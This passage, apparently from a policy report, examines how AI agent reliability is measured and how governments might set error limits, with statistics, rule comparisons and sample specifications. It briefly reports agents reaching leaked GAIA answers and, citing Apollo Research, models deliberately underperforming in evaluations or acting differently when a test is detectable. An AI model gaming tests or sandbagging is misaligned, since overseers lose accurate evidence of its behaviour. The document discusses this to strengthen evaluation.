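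Published scores depend on which version of the formula the researchers used. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, explains that the original formula wrongly gave zero to every task without five identical results, so four successes in five scored 0 instead of 0.36. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of the study, reported scores of 0.30 to 0.75. The corrected scores on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87.

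Five runs also make an agent look slightly more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task should score 0 for consistency, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because it would get the same result in four or all five runs of some tasks by chance. An agency that cares about consistency should therefore run each task more than five times.

The **robustness** score is the agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions cuts accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9. The rewordings imitated real users' typos, abbreviations and fragments but kept the meaning the same, so they don't test whether a user who hopes for a particular finding can change the agent's conclusion.

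The test of how agents handle faulty tools seems to have been mild. Faults struck 20% of tool calls, but in Rabanser and colleagues' published code outline, the software retries a failed call up to three times before passing the fault to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would end in a failure that the agent had to handle. Near-perfect scores on this measure therefore don't show that an agent could cope with a long outage.

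**Predictability.** Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines both. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, so an agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task it gets right and 0.81 on one it gets wrong.

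**Safety.** A language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each task and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. It also graded how serious the errors were. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

An agent that causes a disaster in 1% of tasks (severity 1) gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks (severity 0.25). Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate limit.

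They also argue that such measurements could have given early warning of well-known failures, such as New York City's chatbot giving businesses illegal advice. In their view, repeated runs would have shown the chatbot answering the same question in different ways, and a calibration test would have exposed its overconfidence. They did not test the chatbot, so this is hindsight. If it had given the same illegal advice every time, it would have scored 1 for consistency.

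### What the fifteen models showed

This table compares the five most accurate agents with the five least accurate, using averages calculated from the tracker's scores.

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Robustness to faulty tools | 0.95 | 0.99 |
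| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Calibration differs most, and Rabanser and colleagues find that it has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence. If it succeeds 30% of the time, its calibration score is 0.4. If a better version succeeds 80% of the time and still always reports 90%, the score rises to 0.9, but its discrimination score stays at 0.5 because its confidence still doesn't separate its successes from its failures.

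Discrimination matters more to an office that wants its chatbot to refer doubtful questions to staff, and it has improved much less. Discrimination scores rose on τ-bench but stagnated or fell on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker was right 80% of the time but scored only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which cases a person should see.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA. The least accurate agent, at 17%, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of several agents four times as accurate, because it kept failing the same tasks.

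Recent models broke fewer rules. In τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which should worry any agency that wants an AI agent to handle payments.

An agent's reliability also depends on the task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 consistency on one benchmark, and 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on the other. An agency can't assume that a score from one kind of task will hold for its own tasks.

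The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each. A language model judged the violations and may have missed some. Where they could, the researchers used the setting that makes a model's output least random, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May 2026, and it has no scores for later models such as Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.1.

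The "small improvements" also look small partly because of the scale used. The overall score rises from 0.69 for the least reliable agent on the tracker to 0.87 for the most reliable, which cuts the gap to a perfect score of 1 by more than half.

### Whether accuracy could become enough

Separate reliability measures are useful because two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in ways that matter. For example, one may fail on a known group of questions while the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these measures would be redundant for an agent that always succeeded, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty, but they point out that today's agents are far from perfect accuracy.

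Their own results partly support the objection. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable, and across all fifteen the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.9. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, since an overconfident agent's Brier score improves whenever it becomes more accurate. An agency that knew only the accuracy of two products could make a fair guess at which had the better overall reliability score, but not at which would detect its own mistakes.

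In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there, but they call their findings tentative. They note that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The study does not test that expectation.

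Even 99.9% accuracy may not be enough, because a chatbot that answers 500,000 questions a year would still get 500 wrong. If a supplier claimed that accuracy, the agency would need a large test to confirm it.

### How many tests a claim needs

Engineers usually measure reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this measure is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. Nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks the agent will face or what environment it will work in. A benefits office can apply the measure more easily to its own chatbot because it can settle all three.

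Failure needs a careful definition. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on unsound reasoning, as GOV.UK Chat's answer about childcare may have done. They would count a justified referral to a person as a success.

Once markers know what to look for, the number of cases follows from a short calculation. If a system fails at a rate r and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

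r ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, an agency can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

| Failure limit | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 1 in 1,000 (99.9% reliable) | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |
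| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.75 million | 7.75 million |

If an expert takes five minutes to mark an answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours. A national benefits office can staff that. Three million answers would take 250,000 hours, or about a year's work for 150 people.

A system has to be much better than the limit to be likely to pass. A system right at the limit, failing once in 1,000 answers, has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance. To avoid rejecting a good system, an office can plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures, but it has to set the test size and the number of failures allowed in advance. If it instead repeated the 3,000-answer test until one had no failures, a system right at the limit would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

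The trials also have to be independent. Repeating a task reveals little about other tasks, so an office that asks 100 questions 30 times each has not tested 3,000 questions. After the researchers removed faulty tasks, τ-bench had 26 left, and each agent did every task five times, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent succeeded in all 130, its failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, the limit for 26 separate tasks, rather than 2.3%, the limit for 130. Even the 11% limit assumes the tasks are a fair sample of the airline's work.

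A limit on the failure rate for all claimants may not hold for each group. If 5% of the 3,000 questions concern income earned abroad, the test contains only 150 such questions. If none of them fail, the office can claim only a 2% limit for claimants with foreign income. To promise them a limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 questions about foreign income.

### Where testing stops being enough

Confirming aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours of failure-free testing. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft for 340 years, without any change to the software.

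Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also found that reliability growth models, which use the record of past failures and repairs to predict how often the repaired software will fail, still require an excessive amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that engineers often can't build systems that meet the most demanding requirements, and more often can't demonstrate that a system meets them. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

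A record of running without failure is weaker evidence of future reliability than it seems. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand. The chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50%. To be more confident than that, the engineer needs some other reason to think the system is reliable.

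These limits apply to ordinary software as well as AI, but they affect some government uses much more than others. An office can test a chatbot against a maximum failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose instead that a defence ministry wants a drone that attacks a wrong target no more than once in 100,000 attacks. It would need 300,000 realistic trials without a mistake, and it would have to repeat them in conditions that might change how the drone behaves, such as fog or snow.

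A simple barrier outside the model can reduce how much an agency has to prove through testing. For example, a benefits office could write a short program that stops a payment only after a caseworker has signed the decision. Engineers can read such a program line by line and check every combination of inputs, which nobody can do with a language model. The office then has good evidence that the model can't stop payments by itself, but still has to measure how often caseworkers sign wrong decisions.

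Experience with a system in use also helps show how reliable it is, if someone records how much it has been used. Ten wrong decisions would be alarming in 500 cases but reassuring in 5 million. Pan and colleagues note that incident reports usually leave out the amount of use, so they can show how systems fail but not how often.

Separate safeguards help, but an agency can multiply their failure rates to get a combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli questioned that assumption for life-critical software that relies on several separately written programs. Experiments can't establish that the programs fail independently at the very low failure rates such software requires, because ruling out joint failures would take about as many trials as testing the whole system.

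### A second model as a check

A second copy of the same model is a weak check because it tends to repeat the first one's errors. A different model may repeat some of them too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents often share training data and tend to fail in related ways. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong age limit for a benefit, models from two companies may both have learned it. Two models that work from the same outdated guidance can also both give last year's deadline.

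Models can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 1% of the easy questions and 41% of the hard ones wrong, and 10% of questions are hard. Each model is then wrong on 5% of all questions. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 1.7% of all questions, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent overall.

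An office can measure how much two models' errors overlap in much the same way as it measures how many errors its reviewers miss. If the second model catches 20 of 50 errors that the first one made, it misses 60% of them, and the office should use that figure instead of the second model's general accuracy. With only 50 errors, the true share missed could be from about 45% to 75%.

A second model is still worth using if it is cheap to run and catches some errors. When a rule is simple, ordinary software is often a better check because it won't repeat a mistake both models learned from the web.

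Shared errors can also distort the tests, because developers often use one model to mark another's answers. If both models have learned the same false rule, the marking model will pass wrong answers based on it, and the measured failure rate will be too low. A larger test will only make the office more confident in the wrong figure. To measure how often this happens, people who know the rules should mark a random sample of the same answers, including those the marking model passed.

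### When a good test result misleads

A test shows how reliable a system is only on questions like those in the test. Suppliers often write test questions in clear sentences that contain every relevant fact, while claimants leave facts out. Old questions from an office's records are better, but they omit people who gave up before asking, and they can't cover future rule changes. A representative test needs new questions from all the channels people use.

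The answers used for marking can be wrong too. An earlier study found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong official answers or unclear instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents became more accurate and seemed much better calibrated. Confident, correct answers had previously been marked wrong because the official answers were wrong. An office should expect the same problem in its own tests and have a second expert review every answer the first expert marks wrong.

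Agents may also find the answers to a test. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents taking the GAIA test could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that many had gone straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. The researchers closed both routes. Leaks can make a weak system look good. If an agent has seen the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right, it will score 84%. An agency should keep its test questions off the internet and away from suppliers, and replace them regularly.

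A test result also goes out of date when the model, documents or tools change, as Pan and colleagues argue. Retesting everything after each change may be too expensive, so an office could start with a short test. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a test of 300 questions has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The same test would probably miss a rise to 1 in 500, which would still double the number of people harmed. If the short test produces no failures, the office therefore has good reason to continue with a cautious release, but it hasn't shown that the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000.

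Finally, a model may behave differently when something about a task suggests that it is a test. GAIA's file names, for example, used to contain the name of the benchmark. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) reports that models have deliberately underperformed in some evaluations, and warns that a test in which nothing bad happens doesn't prove that nothing bad will happen in use. Apollo recommends repeating tests under realistic conditions, starting with unclassified information and low-stakes work and gradually moving to more serious work. How often government systems behave differently in tests is unknown.

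An office can look for a gap between tests and real use without knowing its cause. It can mix a random sample of real answers with the test answers and have the same experts mark them all. If 10 in 1,000 test answers are wrong but 30 in 1,000 real ones are, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Until someone finds the cause, the office should assume the higher error rate is the true one.

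## What a reliability standard for government would have to specify

An agency that has measured its chatbot's error rate still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Official rules on AI in government now cover testing, documentation and oversight in some detail, but they mostly leave that decision to the agency or its supplier.

### What the rules require

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) covers American agencies' AI outside national security systems. The White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* for those systems in October 2024 and rescinded it in June 2026. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all British defence projects that include AI.

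| Rule | Maximum error rate | Evidence required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 25-21 | None | Tests before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring | A reviewer inside the agency who didn't help develop the system |
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | None | Realistic tests and a risk assessment | Where practicable, an authority not directly involved in development |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None | Accuracy figures in the supplier's instructions for use | Usually the supplier itself |
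| JSP 936 | None, but each project must set targets | Proof that the system meets its targets, with confidence to match the risk | A separate verification team, with senior approval for riskier uses |

The American memo requires an agency to have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but doesn't define that level. It does require agencies to shut down a system that lacks the minimum practices, such as testing and an impact assessment. An agency could therefore complete every required document, accept a 20% error rate and still comply. The internal reviewer can raise concerns about the impact assessment, but the official who accepts the risk only has to receive them.

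The memo also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. It would not have covered Michigan's fraud system or Robodebt, although they did more documented harm than any government chatbot so far. The memo lets an agency without access to a model give its test data to the supplier and get the results back. The supplier could then prepare its next version for the same questions.

The 2024 framework dealt with errors more directly. It required agencies to document, where practicable, how they would measure errors and keep them within reasonable limits. Agencies also had to warn readers when they circulated intelligence based solely on AI output. That rule was apparently still in force when the report on the Chinese ship went out in spring 2026, so the report would have needed a warning if it rested only on the chatbot's answer. According to CNN, officials learned about the chatbot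 only later. Software that labels AI-written text automatically would depend less on people remembering to add a warning.

When the White House replaced the framework on 5 June, it ordered a new governance policy for national security systems by 3 September and standard test methods by 3 October. It is unclear whether agencies met either deadline, and the order requires them to publish the test methods only "where appropriate". The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable but, unlike the framework, does not list minimum checks.

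Outside experts disagree about how much this matters. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing comparable replaced the framework's safeguards. Two former officials are more positive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to implement the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, says "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", so he welcomes the plan for the government to build its own means of testing AI.

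Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Suppliers will have to design for an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the level they achieve, which gives buyers a figure to hold them to, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. A chatbot that only explains tax rules would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15 would therefore probably not apply to either of the two systems specified later in this section.

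JSP 936 comes closest to a reliability requirement. Each project must define its performance targets for a stated operating context, and must show, with confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the system meets them. When a team updates a model, it must test the old behaviour as well as the new. If the difficulty of checking a system creates too much risk, the project must not use AI. Leaving the targets to each project makes sense for a ministry that buys both payroll software and missiles, though outsiders may never learn them.

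### Compliance and waivers in 2026

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice in the American memo if following that practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, or state that it has none. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reviewed four agencies' compliance plans in March. It lists existing waivers as "undisclosed" at the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected to issue none, and the small agency was still writing its waiver procedure. Compliance plans don't have to list waivers, so these findings don't prove that any agency broke the publication rule.

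Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices, so some of the gaps that Brookings found in the 2025 records may have been work in progress. Langevin is doubtful about follow-through in general, citing a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. She also expects small agencies to struggle, because even a good chief AI officer can't run tests and reviews without specialist staff.

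The year's clearest audit evidence is about performance rather than compliance with the memo. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had no performance measures for its chat services, so the IRS couldn't have enforced an error limit even if it had had one.

British defence has a similar gap between policy and practice. JSP 936's cover note describes it as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in 2024. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can test well and fail six months into use, and finds that the duty to monitor performance hasn't yet been translated into concrete contract terms. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the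 directive, including whether project teams have adequate evidence.

### Defining the use and its failures

A standard should start by specifying the system's task, the people who will use it, the people its output affects, and the uses the standard doesn't cover. If staff start asking a tax chatbot whether to grant an appeal, its record of answering taxpayers' questions is weak evidence that it will advise staff well. The standard should apply to any system whose output reaches the public or someone making a decision about a person. Agencies then couldn't avoid the standard by arguing that the output isn't the principal basis for the decision, or that the software is too simple to count as AI.

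The definition of failure has to be clear enough for two people to apply it and get the same result. Suppose two tax experts independently mark the same 500 answers from a tax office's chatbot and disagree on 25 of them, or 5%. The office can't tell whether the chatbot meets a 1% failure limit, because the result depends on who did the marking. It needs to clarify the marking instructions and add worked examples until disagreements are rare compared with the limit. The instructions should cover omissions and false reasons as well as false conclusions.

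The standard would also have to sort failures by severity and set a separate limit for each class. With only one overall limit, a supplier could make up for an extra missed deadline by fixing a few broken links. The classes should depend on what could happen to someone who acted on the answer, since an office rarely finds out what people did. Three classes are probably enough, because more would give the markers more to disagree about.

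### Setting limits and testing them

Each class needs its own maximum rate and a confidence level. If experts find 9 serious errors in 1,000 answers, the observed rate is 0.9%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. That test doesn't show that the chatbot meets a 1% limit, so the office needs a larger test or a better chatbot.

The standard also has to specify the unit for the error rate, such as a step or a claim. A supplier could quote an agent's rate per step, but claimants are affected by the rate per claim, which is much higher.

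Neither the supplier nor the manager who wants to launch the system should choose the test questions. JSP 936 requires a separate set of data for verification, and it requires tests to include cases at the edge of the intended use and inputs beyond it. For a public service, the questions should come from real users, with enough from each large group in unusual circumstances to report a separate result for that group.

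### Abstention and human review

A standard should specify when the system must decline to answer. It should also cap how often the system may decline, because otherwise a supplier could meet almost any error limit through refusals. Each refusal should direct the user to another source of help, such as a phone line with enough staff to answer it.

The American memo requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI, but sets no limit on how many of the system's errors they may miss. A standard should set that limit, and the agency should test whether operators meet it by planting errors in the system's output.

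### Keeping the evidence current

Under the American memo, agencies must plan to reassess a system after any change that meaningfully alters its impact. But an agency may not know whether a change does that until it has tested the system again. A better rule would list the events that trigger a test: a new model, filter, set of instructions, search tool or document collection, or a change in the law. Minor changes could need only a short test. Results should also expire after a set period, because people's questions change even when the software stays the same.

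Between tests, experts should grade a random sample of live outputs. JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate", which a contract would have to turn into a number, such as 500 answers a month. The agency should also report serious errors promptly and state how many outputs the system has produced. These reports should go to a central body as well as the agency's own managers, because an error that one agency finds may affect others using the same model.

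### Fallback, redress and switching off

The fallback plan should state how quickly a person can deal with urgent cases and how many cases staff can handle each day. The agency should test the plan at least once a year by switching off the system during a quiet period. Otherwise it may discover during a real outage that the people named in the plan have left.

An agency should promise redress before launch, because after a large error it will have a financial reason to offer less. The American memo gives people affected by an AI-assisted decision access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. That does little for someone who followed wrong advice, since there may be no decision to appeal.

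Finally, the standard needs a condition for switching the system off, a named official with the power to do it, and a test the system must pass before it goes back into use. JSP 936 requires teams to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. If nobody has quantified those bounds, the people who launched the system have to decide whether it has failed.

The condition for a shutdown has to allow for chance. Suppose an office marks 500 live answers a month and its limit is 1 critical error in 1,000. If a single error triggered a shutdown, a chatbot exactly at the limit would have a 39% chance of being shut down in any month. If three errors were required, that chance would be about 1.4%. Under the three-error rule, a chatbot that had worsened to 1 critical error in 100 would still have an 88% chance of being shut down in the first month.

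### Two complete specifications

The first of these invented systems answers 800,000 tax questions from the public a year. The second helps analysts draft 2,000 intelligence reports a year. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Tax information chatbot | Intelligence drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Use and users | Explains personal income tax to the public from official guidance. It can't see tax records, and staff may not use it to decide cases | Drafts reports for trained analysts from documents they select. It can't send reports |
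| Failure | A false statement, or a missing condition that would change what the person should do | A claim its source doesn't support, a lost caveat, or one source counted as several. A sound forecast that turns out wrong is not a failure |
| Severity classes | Minor: wasted time, about £10. Serious: a loss of about £200. Critical: a loss of about £3,000, or of a right the person can't recover | Minor: poor wording. Serious: could change a reader's judgment. Critical: could contribute to a wrongful attack or detention, or a missed threat |
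| Maximum rates | Minor 5%, serious 1%, critical 0.1% of answers, each at 95% confidence | After review, minor 10%, serious 1%, critical 0.1% of reports, at 90% confidence |
| Test conditions | 4,750 recent questions from the public, unseen by the supplier, with no more than 1 critical and 35 serious failures | 600 drafts with no critical failure, from files that include forgeries, repeated sources and leading requests |
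| Abstention | Refers questions that depend on personal records. Must answer at least 80% of the questions within its scope | Marks each claim that lacks a source. May not refuse a judgment just because the evidence is thin |
| Human reviewers | None before the user sees the answer, so review earns no credit | The analyst opens the source of every main claim. Analysts may miss at most 13 of 100 planted critical errors |
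| Retesting | Full test every year and for each new model. 300 questions after other changes | Full test every year and for each new model. 100 drafts after other changes |
| Monitoring and incidents | Experts mark 500 live answers a month. The office publishes critical errors within 30 days | Other analysts check 20 reports a month. Critical errors go to the inspector general within 24 hours |
| Fallback | Staff answer urgent questions within one working day. Deadlines move if an outage lasts over four hours | Analysts write one report in ten without the tool and can cover priority subjects within a day |
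| Redress | Users get a dated copy of each answer. The office waives penalties and repairs losses where the law allows | Every known reader gets a correction within an hour of discovery. People harmed get an independent review |
| Switching off | Three critical errors in a monthly sample, or one wrong answer given to 100 people | One critical error that reaches a reader stops that type of report until staff find and fix the cause |

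The chatbot's error limits are based on what its errors cost users. At the highest rates allowed, errors would cost users an average of £5.50 per answer (50p from minor errors, £2 from serious ones and £3 from critical ones), which is less than the £8 cost of a referral to staff in the earlier example. The limits would still allow 800 critical errors a year, so the specification includes repairing users' losses. To do this, the office would need contact details for the users affected, but some people might prefer to ask anonymously.

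The drafting tool's limit applies to the analyst and the tool together. The test of 600 drafts shows that no more than 1 draft in 200 contains a critical error, and the test of the analysts shows that they miss no more than 20% of such errors. Together, these results mean that a critical error gets past the analyst in no more than 1 report in 1,000. Each test gives 95% confidence, so the agency can be at least 90% confident that both results hold. The calculation is valid only if the errors planted in the analysts' test are as hard to spot as the tool's own. If analysts missed 60% of the tool's errors, the tool would have to make no more than 1 critical error in 600 drafts to meet the limit, and the agency would need 1,800 drafts without a critical error to show that.

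Both systems have the same limit for critical errors, although a critical error in an intelligence report can do far more harm. A limit of 1 in 100,000 might suit the harm better, but to demonstrate it, the agency would need 300,000 reports without a critical error, which is 150 years of output. The specification must therefore also require a second person to check the decisive facts in the original sources before anyone uses force on the basis of a report.

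The rules on abstention differ because Directive 203 calls for a judgment even when the evidence is poor, so the drafting tool has to show how weak the evidence is instead of abstaining.

The chatbot's monthly samples add up to 6,000 answers a year, which would include about six critical errors if its error rate were at the limit. The other analysts would check only 240 reports a year and would expect to find one critical error about every four years. To monitor the reports, the agency therefore has to rely more on readers reporting mistakes and on a record of the source for each claim.

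A single critical error stops the drafting tool, but not the chatbot. A drafting tool at its error limit would make about two such errors a year, so stoppages would be fairly rare, and analysts who still practise without the tool could take over. A chatbot at its limit would make about two a day. Shutting it down each time would leave the public without the service almost all the time, even though it does less harm on average than referring everyone.

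### Limits that go out of date

Critics of fixed limits can point out that AI is improving quickly. The best score on Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall rose from barely above zero to 54 in 11 months. A limit based on the models of late 2025 would now be too easy for the best systems, and suppliers would have little reason to do better. A limit that is too strict could keep a useful system out for years, because governments often take longer to revise a rule than developers take to replace a model. The UK Ministry of Defence also argues that AI technologies vary too much for it to prescribe a single way of checking them.

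Limits based on harm should stay valid longer than limits based on what models can do, because a missed tax deadline costs a household the same whichever model gave the wrong date. Test questions go out of date faster, so the standard should let testers replace them without changing the limits. The limits also need a yearly review, as the White House already requires for national security AI policies. If a new product halves the number of serious errors at the same price, the office should tighten its limit, because keeping the old product would cause avoidable harm.

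This answer is weakest for new kinds of failure. A standard written for chatbots might have no failure class that covers an agent sending 1,000 mistaken letters in an hour. The agency could treat any unlisted failure as critical until someone classifies it, but it can't test in advance for a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Secrecy and outside audit

Intelligence agencies have a good reason not to publish everything a standard would require. If an agency revealed that its drafting tool missed 30% of forged shipping documents, a foreign government would know which documents to forge. Most outside auditors also can't judge whether a report is accurate, because they can't read the secret sources behind it.

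Auditors can be independent without making their findings public. An inspector general has access to secret material and doesn't answer to the manager who bought the tool. Staff from another intelligence agency could write the test questions, and legislators on the oversight committees could see the full results. The agency could publish the structure of its standard, the date of the last test and whether the tool passed, while keeping the detailed error rates secret. The 2024 framework similarly required agencies to keep public lists of any uses they had added to the prohibited and high-impact categories, with secret annexes where necessary.

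The public would still have to trust auditors who work for the same government. Current American policy makes commanders and agency heads responsible, and Horowitz argues that such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Someone wrongly placed on a watchlist because of an AI-assisted report might never learn that the report existed, so any independent review would depend on the agency finding its own mistake.

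### Speed and acceptable risk

CIA Director John Ratcliffe argues for adopting AI quickly. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," he says in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He thinks no such approach exists, so the agency has to be aggressive. The argument has force because rivals will use AI whether or not the CIA is ready, and unaided analysts also miss threats. If a tool would help analysts find an attack plan they would otherwise overlook, people could die because the agency spent a year testing it. An agency may also learn more from a month of real use than from a long series of artificial tests.

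A standard with a maximum error rate allows some risk. The hypothetical drafting tool could produce two critical errors a year and stay within its limit. Ratcliffe's plan to correct course also depends on measurement, because an agency can't correct errors it hasn't noticed. The test in the example needn't take long. If marking a draft takes two hours, 30 analysts could mark all 600 drafts in a week. Meanwhile, other analysts could use the tool for low-stakes work, such as summaries that nobody will act on directly.

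Clear requirements might speed up adoption. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of many potential AI systems in American defence partly to uncertainty about testing and requirements. It proposes that developers state explicit claims about a system and attach evidence for each, starting early in development. A supplier who knows that the agency will require 600 drafts without a critical failure can run a similar test before offering the product. The paper doesn't show how much time this would save.

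Emergencies need a faster route. The American memo lets chief AI officers renew waivers every year, with no limit on how long they last. An emergency waiver should instead expire after perhaps 30 days, and the agency should state in it which test it skipped and how much extra risk it is accepting. JSP 936 has a sensible rule for who should sign. The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister, must approve a use with a critical ethical risk, while lower levels can approve uses with minor risks.

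These answers don't fully meet Ratcliffe's argument. A week of testing may do little harm in peacetime but could be too long during an attack, and nobody can calculate in advance how much harm the delay will do. The people who accept the risk may also not be the ones who bear it. An agency gains speed by circulating an untested report, but if the report misidentifies a ship, the crew faces the boarding party. For some weapons, no practical number of tests could show that they meet a suitable limit. A standard can't settle whether to use such a weapon, but it can require whoever decides to record what the tests have failed to establish.
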